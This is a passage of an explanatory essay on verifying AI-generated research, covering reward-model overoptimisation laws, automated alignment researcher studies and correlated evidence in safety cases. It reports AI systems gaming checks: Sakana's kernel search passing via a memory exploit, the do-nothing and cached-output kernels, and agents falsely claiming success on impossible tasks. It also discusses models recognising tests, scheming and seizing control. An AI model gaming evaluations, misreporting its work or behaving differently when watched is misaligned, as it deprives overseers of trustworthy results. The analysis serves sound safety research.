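| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

In this example, the first ten samples bring more than 70% of the possible gain, and going from 1,400 samples to a million loses less than a fifth of that gain. Plain sampling moves away from ordinary answers so slowly that serious damage takes an enormous number of tries. Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model toward higher scores, can move much further from them. Gao and colleagues found that it follows a slightly different law, d(α − β log d).

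Gao and colleagues suggest that the decline happens because the proxy is scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, were less prone to this decline.

Gao and colleagues proposed the law after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions then held up to n = 60,000. But their ground truth was a model, so the experiment could not capture cases where people's stated preferences differ from what they really want. They also warned that the law might break down for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

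### Newer tests of the law

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning version of the law also fitted these methods, although the judge was GPT-4 rather than people.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how the effect of more search depends on the amount of ground-truth data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of samples that gave the best true score. This score rose roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. A curve in log M fitted nearly as well in some tests, but both grow very slowly. In the idealised version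 of the √(log M) law, doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

Their theory also implies a limit on how much search is useful. The best possible gain depends on the smaller of the search effort d² and roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For best-of-n sampling, d² is close to log n − 1, so the useful number of tries, n, grows roughly in proportion to M. A team that multiplies its search by a hundred without collecting more comparisons should expect little benefit from tries beyond that number, and may get a worse result.

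More search against an imperfect proxy does not always make the true score rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. This proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. The paper also summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true score can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

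In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on a small set of unseen questions dropped from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, even as its proxy reward improved. By the end of training, its accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points, and its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The hump-shaped law therefore describes one common pattern well, but a team can't assume that early optimisation is safe.

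### The Sakana kernels

Imperfect checks cause trouble even in fields where checking takes little effort. In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a search loop similar to AlphaEvolve's. The correctness test compares each kernel's output with that of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and the loop then gives the LLMs up to five earlier kernels that passed, ordered from slowest to fastest. On 250 tasks from a benchmark called KernelBench, the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those. Reported speedups exceeded 50 times for a few operations, and Sakana cited speedups of 10 to 100 times in its announcement, as quoted by Import AI (2025).

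Outsiders found the problem within days by running the code. One user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced it to a subtle bug. He added that the wildly different results from Sakana's two benchmark runs should have been a warning. Sakana then admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Its chief executive, David Ha, said the real improvement was closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report.

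*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) explains how a memory exploit of this kind can work. The test runs the PyTorch version first, which leaves the right answer in the chip's memory. The new kernel then allocates memory for its own answer and may receive the same block, with the right answer still in it. A kernel that does nothing can therefore pass, and it will be extremely fast. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists such do-nothing kernels among the common exploits.

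The false-positive formula explains why the largest apparent speedups were the least trustworthy. Real hundredfold speedups over a standard library are very rare, so p is tiny, and even a small flaw in the test can produce most of the apparent ones. The loop may have made this worse, because a fake kernel that passed the test could go back to the LLMs as the fastest example to learn from.

Later in 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana reviewed 200 KernelBench tasks in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* and removed those that a search could exploit. Without those tasks, the average speedup of their newer system fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times. Some of the removed tasks produced outputs so close to zero that a wrong answer could fall within the permitted error. Others had a needlessly slow PyTorch version to beat. In one task, a later step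 always gave 1 whatever the input, so the work before it was unnecessary, and a kernel with the 1 hard-coded ran 124 times faster than PyTorch. Their new benchmark also runs each kernel with several input sizes and starting states, and times it in more than one way.

These repairs fixed particular flaws in the checks, but searches have kept finding others. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports apparent speedups of over 1,000 times from kernels that stored their first answer and returned it on every later run. When *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) deliberately relaxed its rules and reused the same inputs, one program that stored its results scored a speedup of 5,309 times, compared with 20 times on fresh inputs.

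*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured how common reward hacking is by showing agents one set of evaluations and keeping a more realistic set hidden. Of the kernel optimisations, 73.8% improved the visible score without improving the hidden one. Reward hacking became more common as the search went on, rising from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. AI agents searching for alignment methods have also cheated to raise their scores.

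Some evidence points in the other direction. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a series of agents that repeatedly rewrote their own supporting software. Later agents hacked kernel tasks less often, although nobody had selected them for that. The test had only 38 cases, and the researchers could not tell which change was responsible.

### Remedies, and what they need

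A **held-out test** is an evaluation that the search never uses. HPCAgent-Bench keeps the inputs for its final grade secret, and the tool that agents use before then returns only a speedup, so they cannot copy the program's output. To correct for luck, a held-out test can simply be a fresh measurement of the winner, because the new random error played no part in choosing it. The team must use that measurement sparingly. If it compares 150 finalists on the held-out test and keeps the best, the test becomes part of the search and the winner's score is exaggerated again.

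Fresh questions do not help when the verifier measures the wrong thing. Stroebl and colleagues needed a second, more thorough set of tests to detect incorrect programs from weak models that had passed the ordinary tests. Had they used the ordinary tests for both selection and grading, every accepted program would have counted as correct. A held-out test can expose a bad proxy only if it is closer to the ground truth than the verifier is.

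**Several independent checks.** Suppose two verifiers each pass 5% of wrong answers, make their mistakes independently, and never reject a correct answer. Requiring both to accept an answer lowers f from 5% to 0.25%. With p at 1%, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 17% to 80%, and a third such verifier raises it to 99%. With p at 0.01%, getting that share above 90% takes four verifiers.

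Real verifiers often make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined eight LLM judges on competition mathematics, where a randomly chosen judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently, at least six of the eight would have accepted the same wrong answer no more than about 15% of the time, but they did so a third of the time. Taking a majority vote of nine judgements instead of using one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the final results barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change improved them by up to 4.8 percentage points. A team would need questions with known answers to find out whether voting would help.

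A team can also require a higher score for acceptance, which helps if it lowers f by a larger factor than t. If p = 1% and a stricter rule cuts f from 5% to 0.5% but rejects half of the correct answers, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 17% to 50%. The search then needs about twice as many tries to find a correct answer that passes.

A stricter check can make results worse when there are few attempts. Iyengar studied AI agents fixing software faults, with an LLM judging their fixes. When each agent had one attempt, accepting only fixes that the judge rated above 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good fixes and the agents couldn't try again. The right threshold also depends on the generator. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from a stronger generator more often than from a weaker one. The difference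 disappeared when Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, which requires knowing which answers are correct.

Taking only the highest-scoring candidate is the strictest form of filtering, and its results are just as unpredictable. One combined scoring system picked a correct answer 86–93% of the time on the mathematics questions but only about 43% of the time on GPQA, slightly worse than a single LLM judge.

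A team can limit overoptimisation by stopping the search earlier. In Gao and colleagues' law, the best stopping point is α/(2β), but nobody can estimate α and β from the proxy's score alone, because that score keeps rising after the true score peaks. The team therefore has to collect some true scores as it searches. It can also retrain the proxy during the search on fresh human judgements of the unusual answers that the search has begun to produce.

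All of these remedies need some access to the ground truth. Iyengar's method for dividing a budget between generating and checking came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible choice on new tasks, but it first needs a pilot set of answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

Harder problems also require more ground truth. By a standard statistical rule, if a verifier rejects all N answers in a set known to be wrong, its false acceptance rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. In the harder example above, where f had to be one in 90,000, a team would need about 270,000 answers known to be wrong, and the verifier would have to reject every one. Those answers would also have to resemble the ones the search will eventually produce. Sakana's test might have done well on a sample of ordinary faulty kernels, but few of them would have been the kind that passed by doing nothing.

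## Which alignment questions can be checked, and which cannot?

The remedies for an imperfect verifier all need some access to the ground truth, and alignment questions differ greatly in how much access researchers can get. A single project often includes questions that a program can score, questions that have no safe direct test, and many in between.

### From crisp tasks to fuzzy ones

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy, which they take from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree on them.

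The most clear-cut alignment tasks are outcome-gradable, meaning that a program can score the result against known answers or a fixed benchmark. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) lists several areas where researchers now have such scores. One is weak-to-strong training, the problem that Wen and colleagues gave their agents. Another is the behaviour of Anthropic's products, which the company measures with automated audits. Researchers give an auditing model a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the tested model can prevent only by harming someone. The auditing model tries to draw out bad behaviour, and a separate judge model rates the transcript.

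The weak-to-strong score is a more trustworthy measurement than an audit because it relies on labels that the researchers know are correct. An audit relies on a judge model's ratings of behaviour in whatever situations someone thought to try. Leike calls auditing very imperfect but the best available measure of alignment. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic removed a set of training data that had caused much of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.5. The final model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less, so Leike thinks test awareness explains little of the improvement in audit results during 2025.

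Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can write exact rules for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, yet almost everyone gets it right. People can similarly judge whether a transcript shows an AI blackmailing an engineer to avoid being switched off. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. A team can collect careful human verdicts on such transcripts and use them to test a faster, automated judge.

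Human judgement is systematically flawed on hard-to-supervise tasks. Suppose researchers train a small model to hide a goal and then find a technique that exposes it. Someone has to judge how far this result applies to a larger model that might have developed a hidden goal without anyone intending it. If experts tend to overrate such results, asking more experts won't help, because most will be wrong in the same direction. A model trained to win their approval will learn to overrate the results too.

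Leike reports that Anthropic's work on scalable oversight focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 without making much progress. His team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have correct labels for don't benefit from extra reasoning, so their techniques had little to improve. Suitable test tasks are scarce because people must tend to get them wrong, but someone must know the right answer.

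A question can also have a clear answer but no safe test. Whether a model would seize control of its developer's computers if it could is a yes-or-no question, and anyone would recognise the answer afterwards, but a direct test would give the model the chance to do it. The most important alignment questions tend to be difficult both to test safely and to answer clearly.

| Kind of task | Alignment example | Available check | Main weakness |
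|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-gradable | Train a strong model using a weak model's labels | A program with hidden correct labels | The experiment may not resemble the real situation |
| Fuzzy, but people judge it well | Decide whether a transcript shows blackmail | Careful human readers | Too slow for a large search without an automated judge |
| Hard to supervise | Decide what an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a future one | Expert opinion | Experts may share the same mistake |
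| Unsafe to test directly | Find out whether a very capable model would seize power if it had the chance | Indirect evidence | The direct test could cause the disaster |

### Direct tests and safe tests

Researchers often have to choose between a more direct test and a safer one. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, compares this with testing a drug. Giving the drug to a patient is the most informative test, but if the drug fails, the patient may already be dead. An experiment in a petri dish harms nobody but may not predict what happens in a person.

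Capability researchers usually have options between the extremes. Griffin imagines developers training an AI to make money. They could reward it for the value of a virtual trading account, a real trading account, or a whole company that it may build by any legal means. Each option is more direct than the one before and carries more financial and legal risk. But the risk rises gradually, and even an irresponsible company that chose the third would probably get several rounds of feedback.

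Capability researchers can also judge work on many fuzzy tasks by its later effects. It is hard to judge whether a company culture document is good, but its effects may eventually show up in profits, much as a good research idea eventually shows up in benchmark scores. Such feedback may be slow and sparse, but it means researchers don't have to judge each idea in isolation.

The corresponding test in alignment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then adjust the training. Safe substitutes are much less direct. For instance, rewarding research that looks good to human evaluators would encourage persuasive work whether or not it was correct. Capability research could also produce a dangerous system, but Griffin argues only that measuring its success is not usually the dangerous step.

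Griffin traces this disagreement to two others, about how much experiments on today's models can teach us about far more capable ones and about how smoothly models will improve. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, trying methods on one model is a fairly direct and fairly safe test of how they will work on the next. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, takes this more hopeful view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expects developers to keep training their systems as capabilities gradually increase, so no method would have to keep working across one drastic jump in capability. He also thinks researchers can learn a lot from small-scale models of alignment failures.

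Gradual progress would help less with a model that behaves well until misbehaviour is likely to succeed. Griffin has worked on estimating how well a model could tell a test from real use, and concedes that the estimates can't easily rule out an extremely cautious schemer. Such a model might misbehave only in the 0.001% of cases that look most like real use. A random sample would need about 300,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one of these. Griffin thinks language models of 2026 are unlikely to manage this strategy, but says it is harder to show that they can't.

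### How honest research could give a false all-clear

Bowkis and colleagues consider how these difficulties affect a specific plan for automating alignment research. An AI company uses its current model, Agent N, alongside human researchers to work out how to align the next one, Agent N+1. They finish with an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. People hand over more of the research in each round.

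The plan could fail because an agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next model. In the latter case the company would at least know that it had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and ask whether agents that are not scheming could still lead a company to a confident and wrong conclusion. Their argument has four premises:

1. The assessment must be well calibrated as well as reassuring. If it gives a 1% risk, the risk should really be about 1%.
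2. Making one involves hard-to-supervise tasks. Researchers must decide what their proxies reveal about the model, combine evidence whose errors are related, and choose which lines of research to pursue.
3. On such tasks, people make systematic errors, and so do agents trained on human judgements. Human reviewers are likely to miss them.
4. Researchers can't rely on later experience to correct these errors before a company acts on the assessment.

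The agents must therefore do these tasks reliably the first time, and human approval is not enough to train them to do so. Bowkis and colleagues see two other options: training agents on easier tasks and hoping the skill carries over, or developing scalable oversight.

The calibration of an AI company's assessments of new agents is unusually hard to test. A weather forecaster can count how often it rained on days with a 10% forecast, but the company will have few assessments to check, and one bad enough outcome could prevent any further assessments. If a new agent will join the research, the company must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that agent's work well enough to assess its successor.

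History supports the premise about human judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed carrier of light waves, without good evidence. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Physics recovers from mistakes like this because physicists can test the ideas safely. Correction has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

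The argument is weakest if people know that AI research is unreliable and discount it. They would then learn little from a large volume of work, which would be wasteful but would not give them false confidence. However, trusting each paper a little less would not be enough if all the papers could be wrong for the same reason.

### Ten studies with one shared assumption

A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose ten studies test whether a new model is safe, and all ten come out well. A study has a 0.9 chance of coming out well if the model is safe and a 0.3 chance if it is not. The ratio between these chances, 3, is the likelihood ratio. Each good result multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 3. If the odds were even at the start and the studies are independent, the final odds are

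3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1, or a 99.998% chance that the model is safe

Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, every study comes out well whatever the model is like. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the persona selection model, a theory in which training picks out one of the many characters that a model has learned to imitate. The chances of ten good results are then

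- if the model is safe: 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.2 ≈ 0.479
- if the model is unsafe: 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2 ≈ 0.200

The ten studies together have a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, less than that of a single study in the independent case. The chance that the model is unsafe is about 29% instead of 0.002%. Each individual calculation is correct, and each study may be good by the standards of its field.

More studies of the same kind make things worse:

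| Studies, all with good results | Chance of safety if independent | Chance of safety with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 68% |
| 3 | 96% | 78% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 77% |
| 10 | 99.998% | 71% |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | 60% |

The decline comes from the perfect record, because even a safe model should fail about one study in ten. A long run of good results therefore suggests that the studies can't produce a bad one. After ten good results, the chance that the assumption is false has risen from 20% to 59%. One bad result would be reassuring in this example because it would prove that the assumption holds. Nine good results and one bad one give a 99.96% chance that the model is safe.

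Discounting each study separately does not fix the error. A sceptical reader who cut every likelihood ratio from 3 to 2 but still treated the studies as independent would get an answer of 99.9%. Keeping the ratios at 3 but allowing a 1% chance of the shared failure lowers the answer to 97%.

Researchers could test the assumption by running the same ten studies on a model organism, which is a model they know to be unsafe because they deliberately gave it a flaw. If the assumption holds, that model would have about six chances in a million of passing all ten. But a study that detects the added flaw might still miss one that arose naturally, and judging how similar the two flaws are is itself hard to supervise.

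In a real research programme, nobody would know the 20% figure or have a complete list of shared assumptions. Agents may share training data and the biases of the system that rewarded them, human reviewers may share blind spots, and whole fields share methods and concepts. Some links are easy to see, such as when two papers examine a model's internal workings with the same technique. Comparing papers in pairs will miss others. For example, if someone flips two coins and records each result and whether they match, any two of those three facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

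The links can also change when a new model gains an ability. Some researchers worry about gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences how training changes it. If Agent N+1 learned to do this, every study that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once. Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, has raised a similar concern about safety techniques. According to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, there is some reason to expect current techniques could all fail together, for the same basic reasons.

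A company could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would leave fewer links to consider, but the company would then depend on the agent's choice. Safety engineers use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to record how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Such a network could do the calculation above for hundreds of studies, but someone would still have to supply the 20% figure.

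### Why people may miss errors made by AI

Human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in automated research to be harder to spot.

They point first to optimisation pressure. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Searching against an imperfect verifier has the same effect, and here the verifier is the human reviewer.

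Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, because no human colleague would make them. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file named scheming_test.py, where the model under test could read the name. A reviewer who knew to look would spot that immediately. But models can sometimes recognise an author from subtle features of a text, and a model could similarly recognise a test from clues that no person would check.

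Some correct solutions may depend on concepts or patterns that people can't follow, in which case reviewers couldn't tell whether such an argument was sound. This is the most speculative of the five reasons because it concerns methods for aligning superintelligence that nobody has found yet.

The other two reasons concern the body of research as a whole. Agents that share weights and training are likely to have more mistakes in common than a varied group of people would. Repeating an experiment many times with the same model would expose accidental errors but probably miss these shared ones. The agents also produce far more work than people do, which puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly and makes it harder to trace which results depend on which.

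These problems could grow as people delegate more work to agents. Human researchers now choose most of the alignment scores, and agents try to raise them. If agents begin to design the scores too, a hidden flaw in one score would affect every later study that optimised it.

There is good evidence that agents misreport difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience of AI systems that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger or harder tasks. This evidence comes from failures that people caught, so it shows that agents make the errors the argument requires but not how many errors reviewers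 miss.

### Judging the process as well as the result

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more optimistic about automating this work, partly because people can examine how an AI produces its research as well as the research itself. He calls these process-focused and output-focused evaluation. For a string theory textbook, output-focused evaluation would be trying to follow the physics, and process-focused evaluation would be looking into the authors' reputations and the peer review.

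Most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect seems incapable of inventing it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a code review is more useful when the employee who wrote the code is known to be honest, because the reviewer only needs to catch accidental bugs, not carefully hidden ones.

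When an AI does the research, evaluating the process means predicting how the AI will behave on tasks whose results people can't judge. Suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2, but not 3. They can train a model on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2, which gives some evidence about how it will do at difficulty 3. They can also look inside the model for signs of deception. Like Bowkis and colleagues, Carlsmith sets scheming aside for this part of the argument, since a scheming model could distort the evidence on purpose.

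Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet make such predictions reliably. They consider an agent meant to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Its developers might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which is a similar task and easy to score. But if those tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will learn whatever they measure instead. The developers couldn't find this out directly, because they can't score the task they care about.

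Carlsmith is also optimistic because he sees a lot of alignment research as ordinary empirical science. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research just aims to improve a number. In ordinary sciences such as biology and physics, researchers ask fuzzier questions about whether an experiment was well designed and which explanation fits the data, but further experiments or mathematics can settle many of them. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and futurism, people rely mainly on thinking and arguing, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Relativity was an original idea, but it counts as ordinary science on this definition because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

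Carlsmith's examples of empirical alignment work include the finding that training language models on insecure code made them notably misaligned. Another is that penalising a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its reward hacking without removing it. Other researchers can repeat such experiments and test rival explanations. They have better access to what they study than most biologists do, and their experiments run at computer speed, often with less computing power than capability research needs. Carlsmith classes the study of new threats, general theories of agency and overall safety strategies as mostly conceptual.

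Leike's account of his field supports the view that most of the work is checkable. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all the research code and doing most of the reading of transcripts. He estimated that decisions requiring research taste took up a very small fraction of researchers' time. But the time a task takes is a poor guide to its importance. In the ten-study example, the experiments might take a year and the discussion of their shared assumption an afternoon, yet that discussion accounts for the difference between 99.998% and 71%.

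Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. His first goal is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which is far short of superintelligence. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build one without major conceptual advances that no experiment could check. Many such AIs could then study how to evaluate the conceptual work.

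He also expects commercial pressure to help. Companies want AI that can develop medicines and business strategies, which also can't be scored quickly, so they have reason to invest in better evaluation. But he thinks a mistake in a safety case could be irreversible, while one in capability research may waste a training run. Companies might also learn how to evaluate such work only after their models have become dangerous.

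### Is checking research easier than producing it?

Much of this disagreement goes back to an older dispute over whether people could verify alignment research done by AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for arguing that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity, has argued that they could not. Christiano replied that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research and development. Leike made the same claim in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, and explicitly included alignment research.

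John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, sees the question as the main source of his disagreements with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he argues from objects in his house, such as his keyboard, refrigerator and water bottle. He says that if he researched any of them thoroughly, he would usually find defects he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these defects, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to miss defects in the same way, because they don't know which properties to look for.

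Readers of the essay raised good objections. One reader, on learning more about popular products, had usually found them better designed than they seemed. A buyer with limited time can also choose a useful refrigerator without finding the best one. The example therefore shows that people often accept work with hidden flaws, but not how often those flaws are serious.

Another reader objected that Wentworth was attacking the claim that checking is easy, when the usual claim is only that checking is easier than producing. The difference matters for automation. If a research result takes ten years to produce and one year to check, checking is ten times easier but still far too slow for agents that produce several results a day. Wentworth answered that his argument doesn't require most properties to be hard to check. If people's survival depends on even one property of an AI system that they can't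 verify, they can't safely delegate that system's alignment.

Even in mathematics, checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing one. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is easy, but no general method can decide whether any given program will stop. A reviewer can often avoid this difficulty by rejecting any program whose behaviour is not obvious and asking for a simpler one. Reviewers of alignment research could likewise insist on arguments they can follow. This works when reviewers know that something is unclear, but not when they feel sure and are wrong, and optimisation for approval tends to leave errors of the second kind.

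Sometimes even the outcome does not show who made a mistake. In an example from the discussion of Wentworth's essay, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part is right. When the product fails on launch, a worker who made one connector can't tell whether it was good, and finding out would be a large project in itself. A safety case assembled from hundreds of studies could have the same problem.

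Christiano agrees that people normally solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails. He also expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to solve it until it is too late. Some of the highest-level questions would then depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning. But he rejects the claim that researchers can't learn from experiments and failures before the first attempt that really matters.

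His appeal to experience is most convincing for ordinary experiments and work that can be graded by its outcome. In most kinds of engineering, somebody eventually uses the product and finds out whether it works, which is partly why checking seems easy. Researchers can't safely run the equivalent test on a very capable AI.

A specific criticism is often easier to check than a general assurance. If an AI reports a security hole in a program, an engineer can try to break in through it, but there is no such direct test for a report that the program has no holes. Debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a judge, is meant to use this difference.

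## What happened when AI agents searched for alignment methods against a score?

During 2026, researchers began giving alignment problems to teams of AI agents, called automated alignment researchers (AARs), and letting them run experiments for days at a time. Two detailed studies came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team studies automated research, has described three of its own runs. Some of the scores were far higher than human researchers had achieved. To find out what the agents had actually achieved, the researchers needed other tests that the agents were not trying to pass.

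### A weak teacher and a stronger student

For the weak-to-strong problem, Wen and colleagues used two small open models. The teacher, which stood in for human supervisors, had half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the more capable student had four billion. The task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The teacher's labels contained many mistakes, but a student trained on them can still become more accurate than its teacher, because it already has some sense of what a good answer looks like and the labels only need to bring that out.

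The score is called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75, because it closes 15 points of the 20-point gap.

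Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. They shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned only a score. After 800 combined hours, their best method reached 0.97. The agents' search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

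The forum post *Takes on automating alignment* objects that people might have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. Nobody has tested this. The human baseline was modest because the two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. But 800 hours of human work would cost $120,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid researchers in the later study. Even if people learn more from each experiment, a team with a fixed budget might still do better with agents.

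### How one of the methods works

One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, treats each of the teacher's labels as evidence that may be wrong:

1. It asks the untrained student which answer is better, using several wordings and both orders of the two answers. The average reply gives a first guess, and the spread of the replies shows how firm the guess is.
2. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples. Without correct labels to count errors, it looks for the error rates that best explain the teacher's labels, given the student's guesses.
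3. It combines the guess and the label into a probability that each answer is the better one.
4. It trains the student on these probabilities, uses the trained student's predictions to improve the estimates, and repeats the process.

For example, suppose the student gives answer A a 30% chance of being better than answer B, and the teacher chooses A. If the teacher is right 90% of the time on examples like this, the chance that A is better rises to 79%. If the teacher is right only 60% of the time, the chance rises to 39%, so the method still favours B.

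Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, relied partly on the idea that a sound preference should not change when the two answers swap places. The agents could measure this consistency without correct labels. Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, and spent far less time understanding and checking them than inventing them would have taken. That supports Christiano's view that checking research is easier than producing it, at least on a problem where hidden labels had already shown which methods worked.

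### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test questions became part of the search, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Results on other data are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to two new tasks: judging whether answers to math problems were correct and whether computer programs were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods.

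Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

A good score on unfamiliar questions can still be misleading. In mathematics and coding, some methods exploited accidental patterns in the data and also did well on the questions the researchers had set aside to test generalisation. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets, as they did with the two methods above.

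Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The method improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. Nobody has reported a production test of the method with a PGR of 0.97.

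The label-correcting method failed at its first step because the larger model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences too simply, by making the model choose A or B without any reasoning. One failed attempt is little evidence of how other methods would do, but the study therefore has no evidence of a benefit in a real product.

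### Ten failures with public benchmarks

In August, Chen and colleagues moved from an experimental stand-in for supervision to ten kinds of bad behaviour: sycophancy, giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in documents (prompt injection), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each, they chose a small open model that did badly on existing benchmarks. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then had up to 48 hours to find a training method that improved the model.

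The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve but could not see the test questions. Before each experiment, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method. A separate AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

Each method's score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap it closed on three to five benchmarks. For three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the three shares multiplied together. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps scores 43%, while an ordinary average would give it 63%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero, however well it does on the others.

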